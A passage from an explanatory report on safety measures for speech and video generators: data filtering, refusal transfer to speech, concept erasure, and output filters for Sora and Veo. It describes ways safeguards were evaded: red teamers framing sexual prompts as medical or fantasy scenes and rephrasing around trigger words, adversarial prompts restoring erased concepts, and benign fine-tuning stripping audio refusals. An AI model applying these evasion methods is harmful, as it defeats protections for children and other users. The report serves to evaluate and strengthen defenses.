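Glasses are a rough substitute for sexual content, and the models tested were small by commercial standards. Creţu and colleagues expect larger models to be easier to misuse, because the same filter would miss more children in a larger dataset. However, the main weakness they found was in detecting children, and a developer can filter out sexual content instead. That is closer to what OpenAI describes for Sora, whose filter removed the most explicit material. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 also left out images that scored high for sexual content, but other researchers still got explicit pictures from it. The most thorough attempt was OpenAI's, with an early image generator whose training data contained no people. Its researchers couldn't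 get it to draw a person. This solved the problem but made the model useless for most purposes.

### Why filtering does little against voice cloning

A model has to learn to produce sexual content, and filtering can at least limit how many examples it trains on. Voice cloning, however, is a general skill. A speech model trained on thousands of speakers learns how voices differ and how to keep one consistent across sentences, and it can apply that skill to a recording supplied later. Removing a singer's recordings from the training data doesn't stop a user from uploading a clip of her for the model to clone.

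In rare cases during testing, OpenAI found that GPT-4o unintentionally imitated the user's voice, which was presumably not in its training data. This suggests that a model can clone a voice it was not trained on. To remove that ability through filtering, a developer would have to train on very few voices, and the model would probably then struggle to understand different speakers and accents. No published experiment seems to have measured how filtering affects voice cloning.

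The results for faces are very similar. Creţu and colleagues used eight photographs of each of three child actors who had become famous after the datasets were collected. The models produced no likeness when prompted with the actors' names, but after brief training on the photographs, they produced pictures of the actors wearing glasses. The filtered models did this about as well as the unfiltered ones. So filtering may keep a model from learning to imitate a famous person by name, but it offers no protection once a user can supply a photograph or a recording.

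### Before or after pre-training

In its 2024 report on GPT-4o, OpenAI wrote that most effective testing and mitigation happens after pre-training, because filtering alone can't deal with "nuanced and context-specific harms". OpenAI mentions a generated scene of a protest, which might be used in a film or might circulate as footage of a real event. Filtering the training data can't determine in advance how the scene will be used. Filtering alone also can't prevent a model from generating sexual dialogue in a child's voice, unless the developer removes all children's voices or all sexual dialogue from the training data.

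OpenAI reports using classifiers to reduce harmful or sensitive content in the training data for GPT-Live. The experiments suggest that such filtering is worth doing, since it did not reduce image quality in Friedrich and colleagues' test, but the gain was modest. Removing all the flagged images from ordinary data lowered the success rate of prompts that sought unsafe images from 22.8% to 18.3%. Known abuse images should be removed regardless of their effect on the model, because copying and storing them harms the victims again.

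The case for filtering looks strongest when a developer publishes a model's weights, because filtering, like concept erasure, still has an effect when someone runs the model without the surrounding checks. For this reason, Friedrich, who works at the image-model company Black Forest Labs, and his colleagues call such training measures the more durable ones.

That durability has limits, because retraining can make a filtered model less safe even when nobody intends to misuse it. The researchers retrained each model on a small collection of attractive images, all of which the four classifiers had labelled safe. The cleanest model's rate of unsafe images rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, which was higher than the unfiltered model's rate before retraining. It was still the safest of the retrained models, but its lead over the worst shrank from 9.8 percentage points to 6.9.

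Creţu and colleagues go further and conclude that filtering children out of the training data gives no protection once the weights are public. This is true for an offender willing to spend 16 minutes retraining the model. It's less clear for people who use the model as downloaded, since filtering did make the unaltered models somewhat harder to misuse. Filtering may also be harder to undo in text models. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues argue in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that it can build tamper-resistant safeguards into text models with published weights. One possible reason is that restoring dangerous technical knowledge takes more material than restoring the look of a cartoon cat, which took 200 pictures.

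## What can further training change after pre-training?

Post-training changes how a model behaves after filtering has limited what it learns. Developers of speech models can reuse much of their existing safety training for text, because a model that refuses a written request usually refuses the same request read aloud. Video generators can't refuse in words, so researchers try to change what these models generate.

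### How refusals carry over from text to speech

Developers teach a language model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with suitable answers, then having it write its own answers and rewarding the better ones. OpenAI used to train its models to judge the request and either answer or decline. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes OpenAI's newer method, which bases the reward on the model's answer. It penalizes unsafe content in proportion to its severity and rewards helpfulness, including safe suggestions when the model shouldn't give users exactly what they asked for.

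In 2024 OpenAI tested whether the refusals GPT-4o had learned in text also worked in speech. According to its system card, the model scored 0.95 in text and 0.93 in audio for avoiding unsafe answers, and 0.81 in text and 0.82 in audio for not refusing harmless requests. An appendix to the card gives another set of results, in which audio scored slightly higher than text on both measures (1.0 against 0.99, and 0.91 against 0.89). Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 probably mean little.

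Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, offer a partial explanation. Many speech models are made by attaching a speech front end to a text model, which has usually already had safety training. Foo and Lee interfered with different parts of five such models and measured how much less likely each became to start its answer with a refusal. Changes inside the text model had large effects, while changes at the point where sound enters it had almost none. In one model, a refusal signal they had located using only written prompts worked nearly as well for spoken ones. The size of these effects depended heavily on which harmless prompts they used for comparison, but the pattern stayed the same. GPT-4o may work differently, since OpenAI trained it on text, sound and images together.

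Text training can't supply every behavior a voice assistant needs, because some requests make sense only with sound. OpenAI used post-training to keep GPT-4o in its assigned voice and to stop it from identifying people by their voices. An early version correctly refused to identify a speaker 83% of the time, and the released version did so 98% of the time. The model was supposed to make an exception for famous quotations, such as by answering "Abraham Lincoln" when someone recited "four score and seven years ago." It handled these correctly 83% of the time, up from 70%, and wrongly refused the rest. OpenAI also trained it not to guess at traits a voice can't reveal, such as intelligence, and to hedge about those a voice can reveal, such as accent. Accuracy on those questions rose from 60% to 84%.

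### What synthetic test voices miss

OpenAI used its own text-to-speech software to read its existing written tests of harmful requests to GPT-4o, then transcribed the spoken answers and ran a text classifier on the transcripts. This let OpenAI reuse years of work on text safety but limited what the tests could find.

Some prompts, such as computer code, don't work when read aloud. Synthetic voices also read clearly and without interruption, whereas users mumble, get angry, and talk over the model in noisy rooms. OpenAI reported anecdotal evidence, without figures, that GPT-4o's safety training was less effective when the audio was poor, had background noise or echoes, or when someone interrupted the model. Scoring transcripts, like filtering them, also misses what they leave out, such as sound effects.

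The use of synthetic voices may matter less than one might expect. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VoxSafeBench*, repeated four of their tests with human recordings of the same scripts, and average scores moved by only about three percentage points. Ivry and Watanabe (2026), in *LALM-as-a-Judge*, also found a small effect when they resynthesized parts of 100 harmless conversations: AI models' safety ratings rose by 0.01 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. But those conversations were already synthetic, so this result is weak evidence about human voices. Their main finding was that the sound of a conversation contained evidence of harm that its transcript lacked, although not every AI judge used that evidence well.

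### GPT-Live's tests on real conversations

OpenAI built two new sets of tests for GPT-Live. One uses audio from real conversations, with the users' permission and personal details removed. The other uses difficult cases that OpenAI generated from its safety policies and converted to speech. Each cell below gives the older voice model's score, followed by the score of its GPT-Live replacement. Higher scores are better.

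| Category | Real audio, main model | Real audio, mini model | Synthetic, main model | Synthetic, mini model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.97 → 0.95 | 0.76 → 0.97 | 0.85 → 0.95 |
| Illicit behavior | 0.74 → 0.97 | 0.60 → 0.94 | 0.63 → 0.97 | 0.63 → 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.78 → 0.84 | 0.57 → 0.84 | 0.47 → 0.81 |
| Personal data | 0.96 → 0.96 | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.90 → 0.97 | 0.79 → 0.97 |
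| Emotional reliance | 0.88 → 0.82 | 0.78 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.91 | 0.72 → 0.89 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 → 0.96 | 0.81 → 0.92 | 0.72 → 0.98 | 0.71 → 0.96 |
| Gore | – | – | 0.61 → 0.97 | 0.80 → 0.96 |
| Hate | – | – | 0.87 → 1.00 | 0.82 → 0.98 |

GPT-Live improved in every synthetic category. The only declines on real audio were the main model's on emotional reliance, described earlier, and the mini model's on sexual content. Neither is statistically significant, but OpenAI doesn't say how many conversations it tested, so readers can't tell how large a drop would have to be to reach significance.

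The comparison also favors the new models. OpenAI chose the real conversations because the older models had made mistakes in them, so a replacement that was no safer overall would still tend to do better on them. The gains on illicit behavior look too large for this selection to explain entirely, but it may explain much of the smaller gains. It also makes the drop in the emotional reliance score a little more worrying.

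In that category, the main model's score rose from 0.72 to 0.91 on synthetic cases but fell on real ones, which shows why OpenAI needed both sets. OpenAI says real conversations are longer and more ambiguous, and some users keep pushing the model toward unsafe answers. A single synthetic prompt also doesn't reproduce how a user can come to depend on an assistant over weeks.

Mental health was the weakest synthetic category even after the improvement. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) considers one possible reason, which is that a good answer to someone in distress has several parts, such as acknowledging the feeling, naming the danger and telling the person what to do. Listeners can't skim a long answer the way readers can, so a spoken reply may leave some of these parts out.

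It's unclear how much these tests measured listening. For the real conversations, OpenAI says it transcribed the audio and then generated a response, but doesn't make clear whether GPT-Live received the recording or the transcript. GPT-Live could also pass questions to a text model during the tests, as it does in ChatGPT, so some of its success may be due to that model. Comparing GPT-Live with the version from before its safety training would show most directly what post-training achieved. Red teamers tested that earlier version, but OpenAI published no scores for it.

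### Does adding speech weaken a text model's safety training?

Independent tests suggest that the answer depends on the model, and probably on how its developers added speech. In *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 520 harmful requests as text and as synthetic speech in six emotional tones. They counted answers without a typical refusal phrase, and separately had GPT-4o judge which were unsafe. The table shows five of the models, with speech results averaged over the six tones.

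| Model | Not refused, text | Not refused, speech | Unsafe, text | Unsafe, speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.9% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 2.7% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.9% | 9.9% | 1.4% | 3.4% |
| SALMONN 7B | 19.8% | 87.0% | 23.7% | 28.1% |
| SALMONN 13B | 30.4% | 75.2% | 48.5% | 73.6% |

Nine of the ten models refused less often in speech, but only six gave more unsafe answers. The smaller SALMONN model almost stopped refusing, yet its rate of unsafe answers rose by less than five points. Presumably, many of the answers it gave instead of refusing were useless rather than dangerous. Counting only refusals can therefore exaggerate the harm.

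SALMONN may have lost some of its ability to follow ordinary instructions, as well as its refusals. *Speech-IFEval* (2025) measured how well speech models follow such instructions compared with the text models they were built on. SALMONN had a "forgetting rate" of 50.2, while DeSTA2, an earlier relative of the DeSTA model in the table, had a rate of 3.6. DeSTA2's developers had trained it on responses from its own original text model, which made its responses less likely to change during speech training. *Speech-IFEval* didn't test safety, and two model families are weak evidence, but the results fit the idea that careless speech training damages a text model's desirable behaviors in general.

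Newer models mostly still refuse harmful requests made in speech. Wang and colleagues tested eight model variants, including Gemini 3 Pro and an audio version of GPT-4o, and found that speech made little difference to how often they refused openly harmful requests. Gemini 3 Pro refused 82.5% of them in English text and 92.1% in clean audio. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) found that Microsoft's Phi-4 gave slightly more toxic answers to speech than to text, while Qwen2 did the reverse.

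The speaker's tone of voice can still affect whether a model answers safely. In Feng and colleagues' tests, MiniCPM-o 2.6 gave unsafe answers to 3.3% of requests spoken in a neutral voice and 16.9% in a very angry one. No single emotion was the worst for every model, so a developer can't fix the problem by training on angry requests alone.

Further training can also easily weaken these inherited refusals. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, retrained three speech models on harmless spoken questions, as a company might to adapt a model to its customers. Before retraining, the models gave harmful answers to between 0.2% and 7.7% of the spoken requests in one standard test. After retraining on randomly chosen harmless recordings, the rate usually rose, in one case from 4.6% to 32.7%. The highest rate was 87.1%, after training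 on harmless recordings whose words most resembled harmful requests. The models apparently still recognized harmful requests but no longer refused them. Roh and colleagues suggest that the refusals were fragile because the models had learned them from text, without reinforcement from audio training.

Two remedies brought the rate close to zero in the study. A developer can choose training recordings that resemble harmful requests as little as possible, or add a written safety instruction when the model is in use. The instruction helps only if whoever runs the model keeps it in place.

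### When only the voice reveals the risk

Text training teaches a model to respond to words, but in some spoken requests the words are harmless and only the voice signals a risk. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, a child asks how to use a power drill. A good assistant would give an adult instructions but tell a child to find an adult. The audio version of GPT-4o answered every such request directly, while Gemini 3 Pro acknowledged the child or declined in 39.5% of cases. When the researchers added "The speaker is a child" to the transcript, the best text model responded appropriately 92.5% of the time.

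The stronger speech models could usually identify a child's voice when asked, but they didn't use that information in their answers, even though Wang and colleagues had told them that the right answer might depend on who was speaking. The strict scoring gave no credit to cautious answers that didn't mention the child, but the models' direct answers were failures by any standard.

Speech also weakened the protection of passwords and account numbers. Gemini 3 Pro repeated or otherwise disclosed them in 23.9% of written tests and 77.7% of clean audio tests. In some tests, the user only asked the model to repeat or format a number they had just supplied, which many people would consider reasonable. Even so, the gap is large given that the written and spoken requests were the same. To close gaps like this, developers would probably need audio safety examples with different voices and backgrounds.

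### Why video generators don't refuse

A language model generates a refusal the same way it generates any other text. In one model that Foo and Lee examined, all 300 recorded refusals began with "I'm", as in "I'm sorry". Further training can make those words more likely after a harmful request.

A diffusion model has no equivalent, because it turns noise into a video whatever the prompt, so training can only change which video it produces. *CleanVideo* (2026) sets two goals for the altered model. It should respond to a prompt containing a banned concept as the original model would if a harmless concept were substituted, so a request for a naked person might produce a video of a clothed one. It should respond to all other prompts exactly as the original would.

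A service can still put a language model in front of the generator to refuse requests, or to rewrite them so that refusal isn't necessary. *VPO* (2025) trained a language model for rewriting. Given a request for a disturbing hospital scene with open wounds and medical waste, the model described a clean, professional hospital instead.

### Training on pairs of videos

Preference training is the closest equivalent to the reward training of language models. The developer generates two videos from one prompt, and a person or a classifier marks the better one, which for safety means the less harmful one. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), then trains the generator on these pairs without a separate model to score videos.

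For a diffusion model, the developer adds noise to both videos and measures how accurately the model removes it. Let *e* be the error of the model in training and *e*₀ the error of a frozen copy of the original. The training minimizes

−log σ( β [ (e₀(safer) − e(safer)) − (e₀(other) − e(other)) ] )

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how strongly the training reacts to differences from the frozen copy. The result is small when the model has become better at reconstructing the safer video and worse at reconstructing the other one. Over many pairs, the generator becomes more likely to produce videos like the safer ones.

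The method depends on suitable pairs. SafeSora, a 2024 dataset of human preferences between generated videos, was an early attempt to provide them for safety. According to the survey *Video Generation Models* (2026), VideoDPO adapts DPO to video generators and builds its pairs automatically, and PhysHPO uses preferences to make motion physically plausible. The survey also reports that preference training for video is often unstable and expensive, and that recent work concentrates on those problems.

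Preference pairs have a further weakness for safety because they teach the model which of two videos is better, even when both are unacceptable. For example, a generator can learn to show a killing with less blood but still show it.

### How concept erasure works

Concept erasure targets a particular kind of content. The most common approach began with image generators, and Ye, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *T2VUnlearning*, extended it to video. The aim is a new model that makes a video less likely the more clearly it shows the banned concept *c*:

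p_new(x) ∝ p(x) / p(c | x)^η

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability that the original model generates video *x*, and *p*(*c* | *x*) is the probability that the video shows the concept. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and η (eta) sets the strength of the erasure.

A diffusion model doesn't calculate these probabilities. At each step it estimates how to change a noisy video to make it more probable, which mathematically is the gradient of log *p*(*x*), written ∇ log *p*(*x*). By Bayes' theorem, *p*(*c* | *x*) equals *p*(*x* | *c*) *p*(*c*) / *p*(*x*). Taking the logarithm and the gradient removes *p*(*c*), because it doesn't depend on the video, and leaves

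∇ log p_new(x) = ∇ log p(x) − η [ ∇ log p(x | c) − ∇ log p(x) ]

The model's prediction of the noise in a video differs from this gradient only by a known factor, so the same equation holds for noise predictions:

ε_target = ε(x_t) − η [ ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t) ]

In this formula, *x_t* is the noisy video at step *t*, ε(*x_t*) is the original model's noise prediction without a prompt, and ε(*x_t*, *c*) is its prediction when the prompt is the banned concept. The part in square brackets is the concept's contribution. Ordinary generation adds a multiple of that contribution to make the video follow the prompt closely, and erasure subtracts it.

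The developer then trains a copy of the model, ε_new, to produce the target whenever the prompt contains the concept. It does this by minimizing the average of

‖ ε_target − ε_new(x_t, c) ‖²

which is the squared distance between the two predictions.

Suppose the original model predicts 2 for one number in the compressed video without a prompt, and 5 when prompted with the banned concept, so the concept adds 3. With η = 0 the target is 2, as though the user had never mentioned the concept. With η = 1 it is −1, and with η = 3 it is −7, so a larger η pushes the model further from the concept.

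Many video generators predict a "velocity", a combination of the noise and the clean video, but Ye and colleagues show that the formula stays the same for these models. The original model generates the noisy training videos, so nobody has to collect real examples of the banned content.

### How well erasure works and what it damages

The formula alone works poorly for video. A model trained to forget "beagle dog" still generated beagles when the prompt described a beagle running across a grassy lawn, and video services usually expand prompts with that kind of detail. Ye and colleagues therefore trained on long, varied prompts. This risked making the model forget lawns too, so they confined the change to the parts of the video that showed the concept and trained the model to keep generating a closely related concept. When erasing nudity, for example, they preserved "person".

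Their results for nudity in HunyuanVideo, a generator with published weights, show how each choice affects the balance. The last column shows the model's score for generating ordinary objects correctly.

| Version of the model | Frames with nudity | Ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.1% | 88.6 |
| Full method, η = 3 | 12.7% | 87.0 |
| Without varied prompts | 50.7% | 86.2 |
| Without preserving related content | 8.4% | 68.4 |
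| Full method, η = 7 | 1.2% | 73.5 |

Further training could erase nudity almost completely, but doing so made the model noticeably worse at everything else. With the moderate setting, about one frame in eight still contained nudity when prompts were written to produce it.

The damage was worse in a smaller generator, CogVideoX-2B. Ye and colleagues erased one of ten kinds of object at a time and checked the results with an image classifier. The classifier recognized the erased object in 7.6% of frames, but its success with the other nine fell from 78.4% to 54.0%. Erasing a public figure's face also made other people's faces less accurate, much more so than in HunyuanVideo. *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (2026), which proposes a competing method, also reports that T2VUnlearning often reduces image quality.

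*FADE* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on one generator, Wan2.1. In the object test, each method had to erase all the tested object types from a single model. The last column measures how much videos generated from harmless prompts differ from real videos, so lower is better. A dash means *FADE* gives no nudity result for that method.

| Method | Erased objects still recognized | Frames with nudity | Distance from real video |
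|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 84% | 147 |
| T2VUnlearning | 65.7% | – | 216 |
| SAFREE | 52.6% | – | 213 |
| VideoEraser | 15.5% | 42% | 203 |
| FADE | 4.9% | 19% | 159 |

SAFREE and VideoEraser alter the internal representation of the prompt and steer generation as it runs, without retraining the generator. FADE combines a quick edit of the weights with a small trained add-on for each banned concept, and switches on only the add-ons relevant to the prompt. Human raters who didn't know which method had produced each clip ranked FADE and VideoEraser in the same order as the classifier.

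T2VUnlearning did far worse here than in its developers' own test, but Ye and colleagues had designed it to remove one concept at a time. Li and colleagues designed FADE to remove many at once and chose a test that suited it. That test is still relevant, because a developer that wants to ban nudity, gore and hundreds of real people would need to erase many concepts. FADE has so far handled 30 at once, all of them celebrities. Afterwards, a face-recognition program identified them in 6.4% of cases. Its recognition rate for ten celebrities whom the researchers wanted to keep fell only from 90.8% to 86.1%.

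Erasure also somewhat reduced violence and hate, whereas filtering the training data had not consistently reduced hate. FADE left 16% to 17% of frames flagged, less than half VideoEraser's rate. All these erasure tests measured only the picture, so they don't show whether a generator with sound would still produce screams.

### Whether erased concepts return

A banned concept can disappear from most of a clip but return in a few frames. For nudity, even one explicit frame matters because someone can save it as a picture. Most tests hide such frames by averaging over the whole clip, so Li and colleagues compared the worst frame with the average. When they removed the part of FADE that adjusts its strength from frame to frame, the average hardly changed, but the gap between the worst frame and the average grew from 2.7 to 8.5 points.

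Deliberate attempts to bring back an erased concept often succeed. Li and colleagues tested four existing collections of adversarial prompts, written to elicit nudity without using the usual words for it. The prompts succeeded between 7% and 32% of the time against FADE, and between 12% and 42% against VideoEraser. Nobody has published attacks designed for FADE, and such attacks would probably do better.

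*PROBE* (2026) tested three kinds of concept erasure on three video generators and found that every method left some ability to produce the erased concept. In some clips, the concept was absent at first and gradually reappeared. Methods that changed the model more deeply were better at keeping the concept from returning, but *PROBE* concludes that current erasure methods suppress a concept in the output without removing it from the model.

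This matters most for published weights. Someone who downloads a generator can run it without SAFREE or VideoEraser, and could presumably leave out FADE's add-ons too. An erasure written into the weights themselves is harder to avoid, but further training may undo it, as it undid most of the effect of filtering in Creţu and colleagues' experiments. A model that still has traces of a concept may need even fewer examples to relearn it than a model that never saw it would need to learn it.

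## How is a finished video checked before the user sees it?

Filtering the training data and retraining the model don't fully prevent a video generator from producing content its developer wants to ban, so the service around the model has to catch the rest. OpenAI published the most detail about how this works in its reports on Sora (2024) and Sora 2 (2025). The Sora app has since closed, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave September 24, 2026 as the closing date for the API.

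### Checks on the request

Sora's blocklists caught only banned words. Red teamers got sexual content past the early safeguards by giving it a medical, science-fiction or fantasy setting, or by using metaphors whose meaning the model could infer. OpenAI says they also learned over many attempts which words triggered the filters, and rephrased their prompts to avoid them.

A language model can catch some of these prompts because it responds to the meaning of a request as well as its wording. OpenAI customized a version of GPT for a few subjects, including deceptive content, and tuned it for high precision. On about 500 synthetic prompts, the filter for deceptive election content had a recall of 98.23% and a precision of 88.80%, so about one blocked request in nine was harmless.

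A classifier usually produces a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the service blocks a request. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. OpenAI set stricter thresholds for uploaded pictures than for text. Sora could still make a video if the text prompt referred to a child, but much stricter thresholds applied for sexual content, violence and self-harm.

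OpenAI also tested Sora's combined filters on roughly 200 requests for nudity or suggestive content. Checks on the request alone stopped 97.25% of them, and adding checks on the finished video raised this to 97.59%, a difference of about one video. The gain may be small because a prompt that gets past the input filters can still produce a harmless clip, which an output filter should let through. OpenAI doesn't say whether the few remaining videos showed nudity.

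### The under-18 classifier

The under-18 classifier's overall recall of 97.86% and precision of 80.95% cover four groups of test images. The table shows the results for each group, including both the accuracy OpenAI reported and the accuracy calculated from its counts.

| Test images | Number | Flagged as a child | Accuracy as printed | Accuracy from the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic children | 1,589 | 1,555 | 97.86% | 97.86% |
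| Realistic adults | 1,370 | 36 | 99.28% | 97.37% |
| Fictitious adults | 965 | 7 | 97.37% | 99.27% |
| Fictitious children | 1,050 | 323 | 69.24% | 69.24% |

OpenAI seems to have swapped the figures for the two groups of adults. The swap wouldn't affect recall or precision, but it would mean the classifier mistook 2.6% of the realistic adults for children, more than three times the 0.7% printed in the card.

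Precision was 97.7% for realistic images alone. OpenAI warned that age-estimation models can systematically underestimate the age of people from some racial groups, but it published no breakdown by race, so it's unclear whether any group was overrepresented among the 36 misjudged adults.

OpenAI later relaxed its rule of rejecting uploads that seemed to show a real child. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes applying tighter thresholds to videos made from such uploads instead of rejecting the uploads. A mistaken flag therefore no longer automatically blocked an adult user, but the output filters had to catch harmful videos of children that the earlier rule would have prevented.

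### Which frames to check

Sora's child-safety classifiers checked two frames from each second of finished video, and its check for deceptive election content used one. Clips lasted up to 20 seconds. At 24 frames per second, a common rate for film, a 20-second clip has 480 frames, so the child-safety classifiers would check 40 of them and the election check would use 20.

Checking one frame every half second gives a 50% chance of missing an image that appears for a quarter of a second. Most harmful scenes last longer, but missing even one frame matters if it is explicit.

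Checking more frames leaves fewer gaps but gives the classifier more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless frames, and one flagged frame is enough to block the clip. If its errors were independent, the share of harmless 20-second clips it blocked would be

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁴⁰ ≈ 3.9%

That is almost forty times the rate for a single frame. But the errors aren't independent, because neighboring frames look alike. A classifier that mistakes a beige sweater for bare skin will probably make the same mistake half a second later, so the real rate would be between 0.1% and 3.9%. A classifier that misses a knife in one frame is also likely to miss it in the next, so 40 frames don't provide 40 separate chances to catch it.

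*SafeWatch* (Chen, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) takes frames from each event in a video instead of at fixed intervals. A small network, trained for this purpose, divides the video into events, such as a fight or a conversation. One frame per event gave the best balance of accuracy and speed. Sampling by event should reduce the risk of skipping a short event, provided the network recognizes it as one.

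Some harm doesn't appear in any single frame. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a step-by-step tutorial on assembling a dangerous device. Each frame may show only a hand and some ordinary parts, and the danger lies in the order of the steps. A filter that judges frames separately and combines the results can't detect this kind of harm, however many frames it checks.

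### Sound and the reasoning model

Sora 2's videos had sound, so OpenAI extended its checks to transcripts of the audio and written descriptions of the scene. It also checked finished videos with a reasoning model custom-trained to apply its content policies. Unlike an ordinary classifier, which gives a score for each category it has learned, a reasoning model can work through a policy step by step. This should help when the answer depends on context, such as whether a wound appears in a first-aid lesson or a torture scene.

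Checking with a reasoning model takes much more computing than checking with a small classifier. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* calls OpenAI's reasoning model Safety Reasoner and says that safety reasoning has used up to 16% of all computing in some of the company's launches. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI reduces the computing needed by first running small, fast classifiers with high recall. The reasoning model then reviews only what they flag.

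The checks on sound were less thorough. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) describes scanning transcripts of generated speech and blocking attempts to imitate living musicians or existing works, but concedes that "perfect protections are difficult" for audio. It mentions no classifier that detects screams or children's voices. Checks on the picture can make up for some of this, since a scream often accompanies a visible attack and a child's voice usually comes with a child's face, but they don't help when the sound comes from someone off screen.

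### Sora 2's test results

To test an output filter, a developer needs harmful videos. OpenAI collected thousands of prompts that red teamers had written to elicit harmful content, and ran them through a "helpful-only" version of Sora 2, its term for a model without the safety training that would make it refuse requests. OpenAI graded the resulting videos, turned them into an automated test and ran its production filters on them. The filters examined frames, captions and audio transcripts.

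| Category | Harmful videos blocked (recall) | Harmless videos let through |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 94.60% |
| Nudity and sexual content, with a real person's likeness | 98.40% | 97.60% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 99.11% |
| Nudity and sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.04% | 96.20% |
| Political persuasion that breaks the rules | 95.52% | 98.67% |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 97.00% |

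The filters missed about 5% of violent videos. For self-harm, they missed only 0.3%, but they also blocked 5.4% of harmless videos, the highest rate of wrong blocks in the table. OpenAI may have set a lower blocking threshold for self-harm because it considered a miss worse than a wrong block.

The filters did better on both measures for sexual content with a real person's likeness than for sexual content without one, so a lower threshold can't explain the difference. The extra classifiers that OpenAI ran on videos of real people, in addition to requiring their consent, may have helped. One set of videos may also have been harder to classify than the other.

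These figures measure only the filters. They don't show how often a Sora 2 user received a harmful video, because the test left out the checks that would have blocked many of the prompts before generation. OpenAI also doesn't say how many videos were in each category, and it reports no results for sexual content involving children or for fraud.

### What the error rates mean for a million requests

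The precision of these filters, like that of the under-18 classifier, would depend on how common harmful requests are. Suppose a service receives a million requests, one in 1,000 of which would lead to a sexual video that breaks its rules. With the error rates for sexual content without a real person's likeness, the filters would give these results:

| | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 harmful videos | 960 | 40 |
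| 999,000 harmless videos | about 38,000 | about 961,000 |

Only about one blocked video in forty would be harmful, even though the filters correctly classified about 96% of harmful videos and about 96% of harmless ones. A developer that judged users by their blocked videos alone would accuse far more innocent people than guilty ones. This is one reason to have people review serious cases before banning an account.

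The real figures would differ from those in this example, including the share of requests that are harmful, which OpenAI has not published. If one request in 100 were harmful, about a fifth of the blocked videos would be harmful.

The rate of wrong blocks would probably be lower in practice, where most people ask for videos that are clearly allowed. The test prompts came from red teamers, so even the harmless videos were likely to be close to the limit of what the rules allow.

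The miss rate is harder to predict. Checks on the prompt would stop some harmful requests before they produced a video, but a determined user can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 3.96% chance of getting through, 20 attempts would give a 55% chance of at least one success. The real chance could be lower, since a filter that blocks one version of a scene will often block the next, and the service may ban the user before the 20th attempt. But users can improve their chances by learning from each refusal, as Sora's red teamers did.

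### What each layer catches

OpenAI's Sora 2 figures don't show how much each filter contributes. The clearest evidence on that comes from still images. For its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), OpenAI ran prompts designed to produce forbidden images. A grader identified the images that broke OpenAI's rules, based on the consensus of ten judgments, and OpenAI recorded whether the prompt checks, the image checks or both would have caught each one. The image generator has a standard mode and a "thinking" mode, which reasons about the request before drawing.

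| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image checks | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the prompt checks | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by either | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 27 images | 58 images |

In standard mode, the prompt checks caught 60 images that the image checks would have missed. If the two layers had made unrelated mistakes, about 20 images would have passed both. The actual number was 27, so some images probably had features that caused both layers to miss them. In thinking mode, 58 images passed both layers, close to the 56 expected if the mistakes were unrelated.

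Thinking mode produced far fewer forbidden images because OpenAI trained it to turn harmful requests into safe ones. The filters caught a smaller share of the forbidden images that remained, probably because the training had already removed the more obvious cases. A filter's recall can therefore fall when the model it checks becomes safer, so the recall measured on videos from Sora 2's helpful-only version may not hold for videos from the released version.

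OpenAI also reports that 99.1% of the standard mode's results and 99.2% of the thinking mode's were safe. These figures include images that didn't break the rules in the first place, which made up 78% of the total in standard mode, so they can't be compared directly with Sora 2's recall. The comparable figure is 96.1%, the share of rule-breaking images that either layer caught. OpenAI doesn't give a rate of wrong blocks for this test. If the grader shared some of the filters' blind spots, the test would also have counted some forbidden images as safe.

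### How Google describes its filters

Developers who build on Google's video generator Veo can see which kind of filter stopped a request. In its documentation, Google Cloud lists twelve categories, each with one or more numerical codes that can appear in an error message:

- children, celebrities and third-party content
- sexual, violent, hateful, toxic, vulgar and dangerous content
- prohibited content, which includes child-safety violations
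- general video safety violations and other problems

One of Google's filters rejects requests to depict children unless the developer has turned on the setting that allows people of all ages and Google has approved the project for this feature. Realistic videos of prominent people need a similar approval. Google also checks the generated videos. If a developer asks for four and receives three, a filter has blocked the other one.

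The codes help a developer work out why Veo rejected a harmless request. They could also show an attacker which filter to get around, much as the refusals did for Sora's red teamers.

Google doesn't publish error rates for any of these categories. In its report on Veo 3, Google says it tested the model with the recommended filters on prompts meant to produce violence, hate and sexual content, and that its measures "effectively reduced" violations, but it gives no figures for violations before or after. OpenAI disclosed more about its filters than Google did, but readers can't tell from its results whether those filters were better than Google's.

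### Video filters from outside the companies

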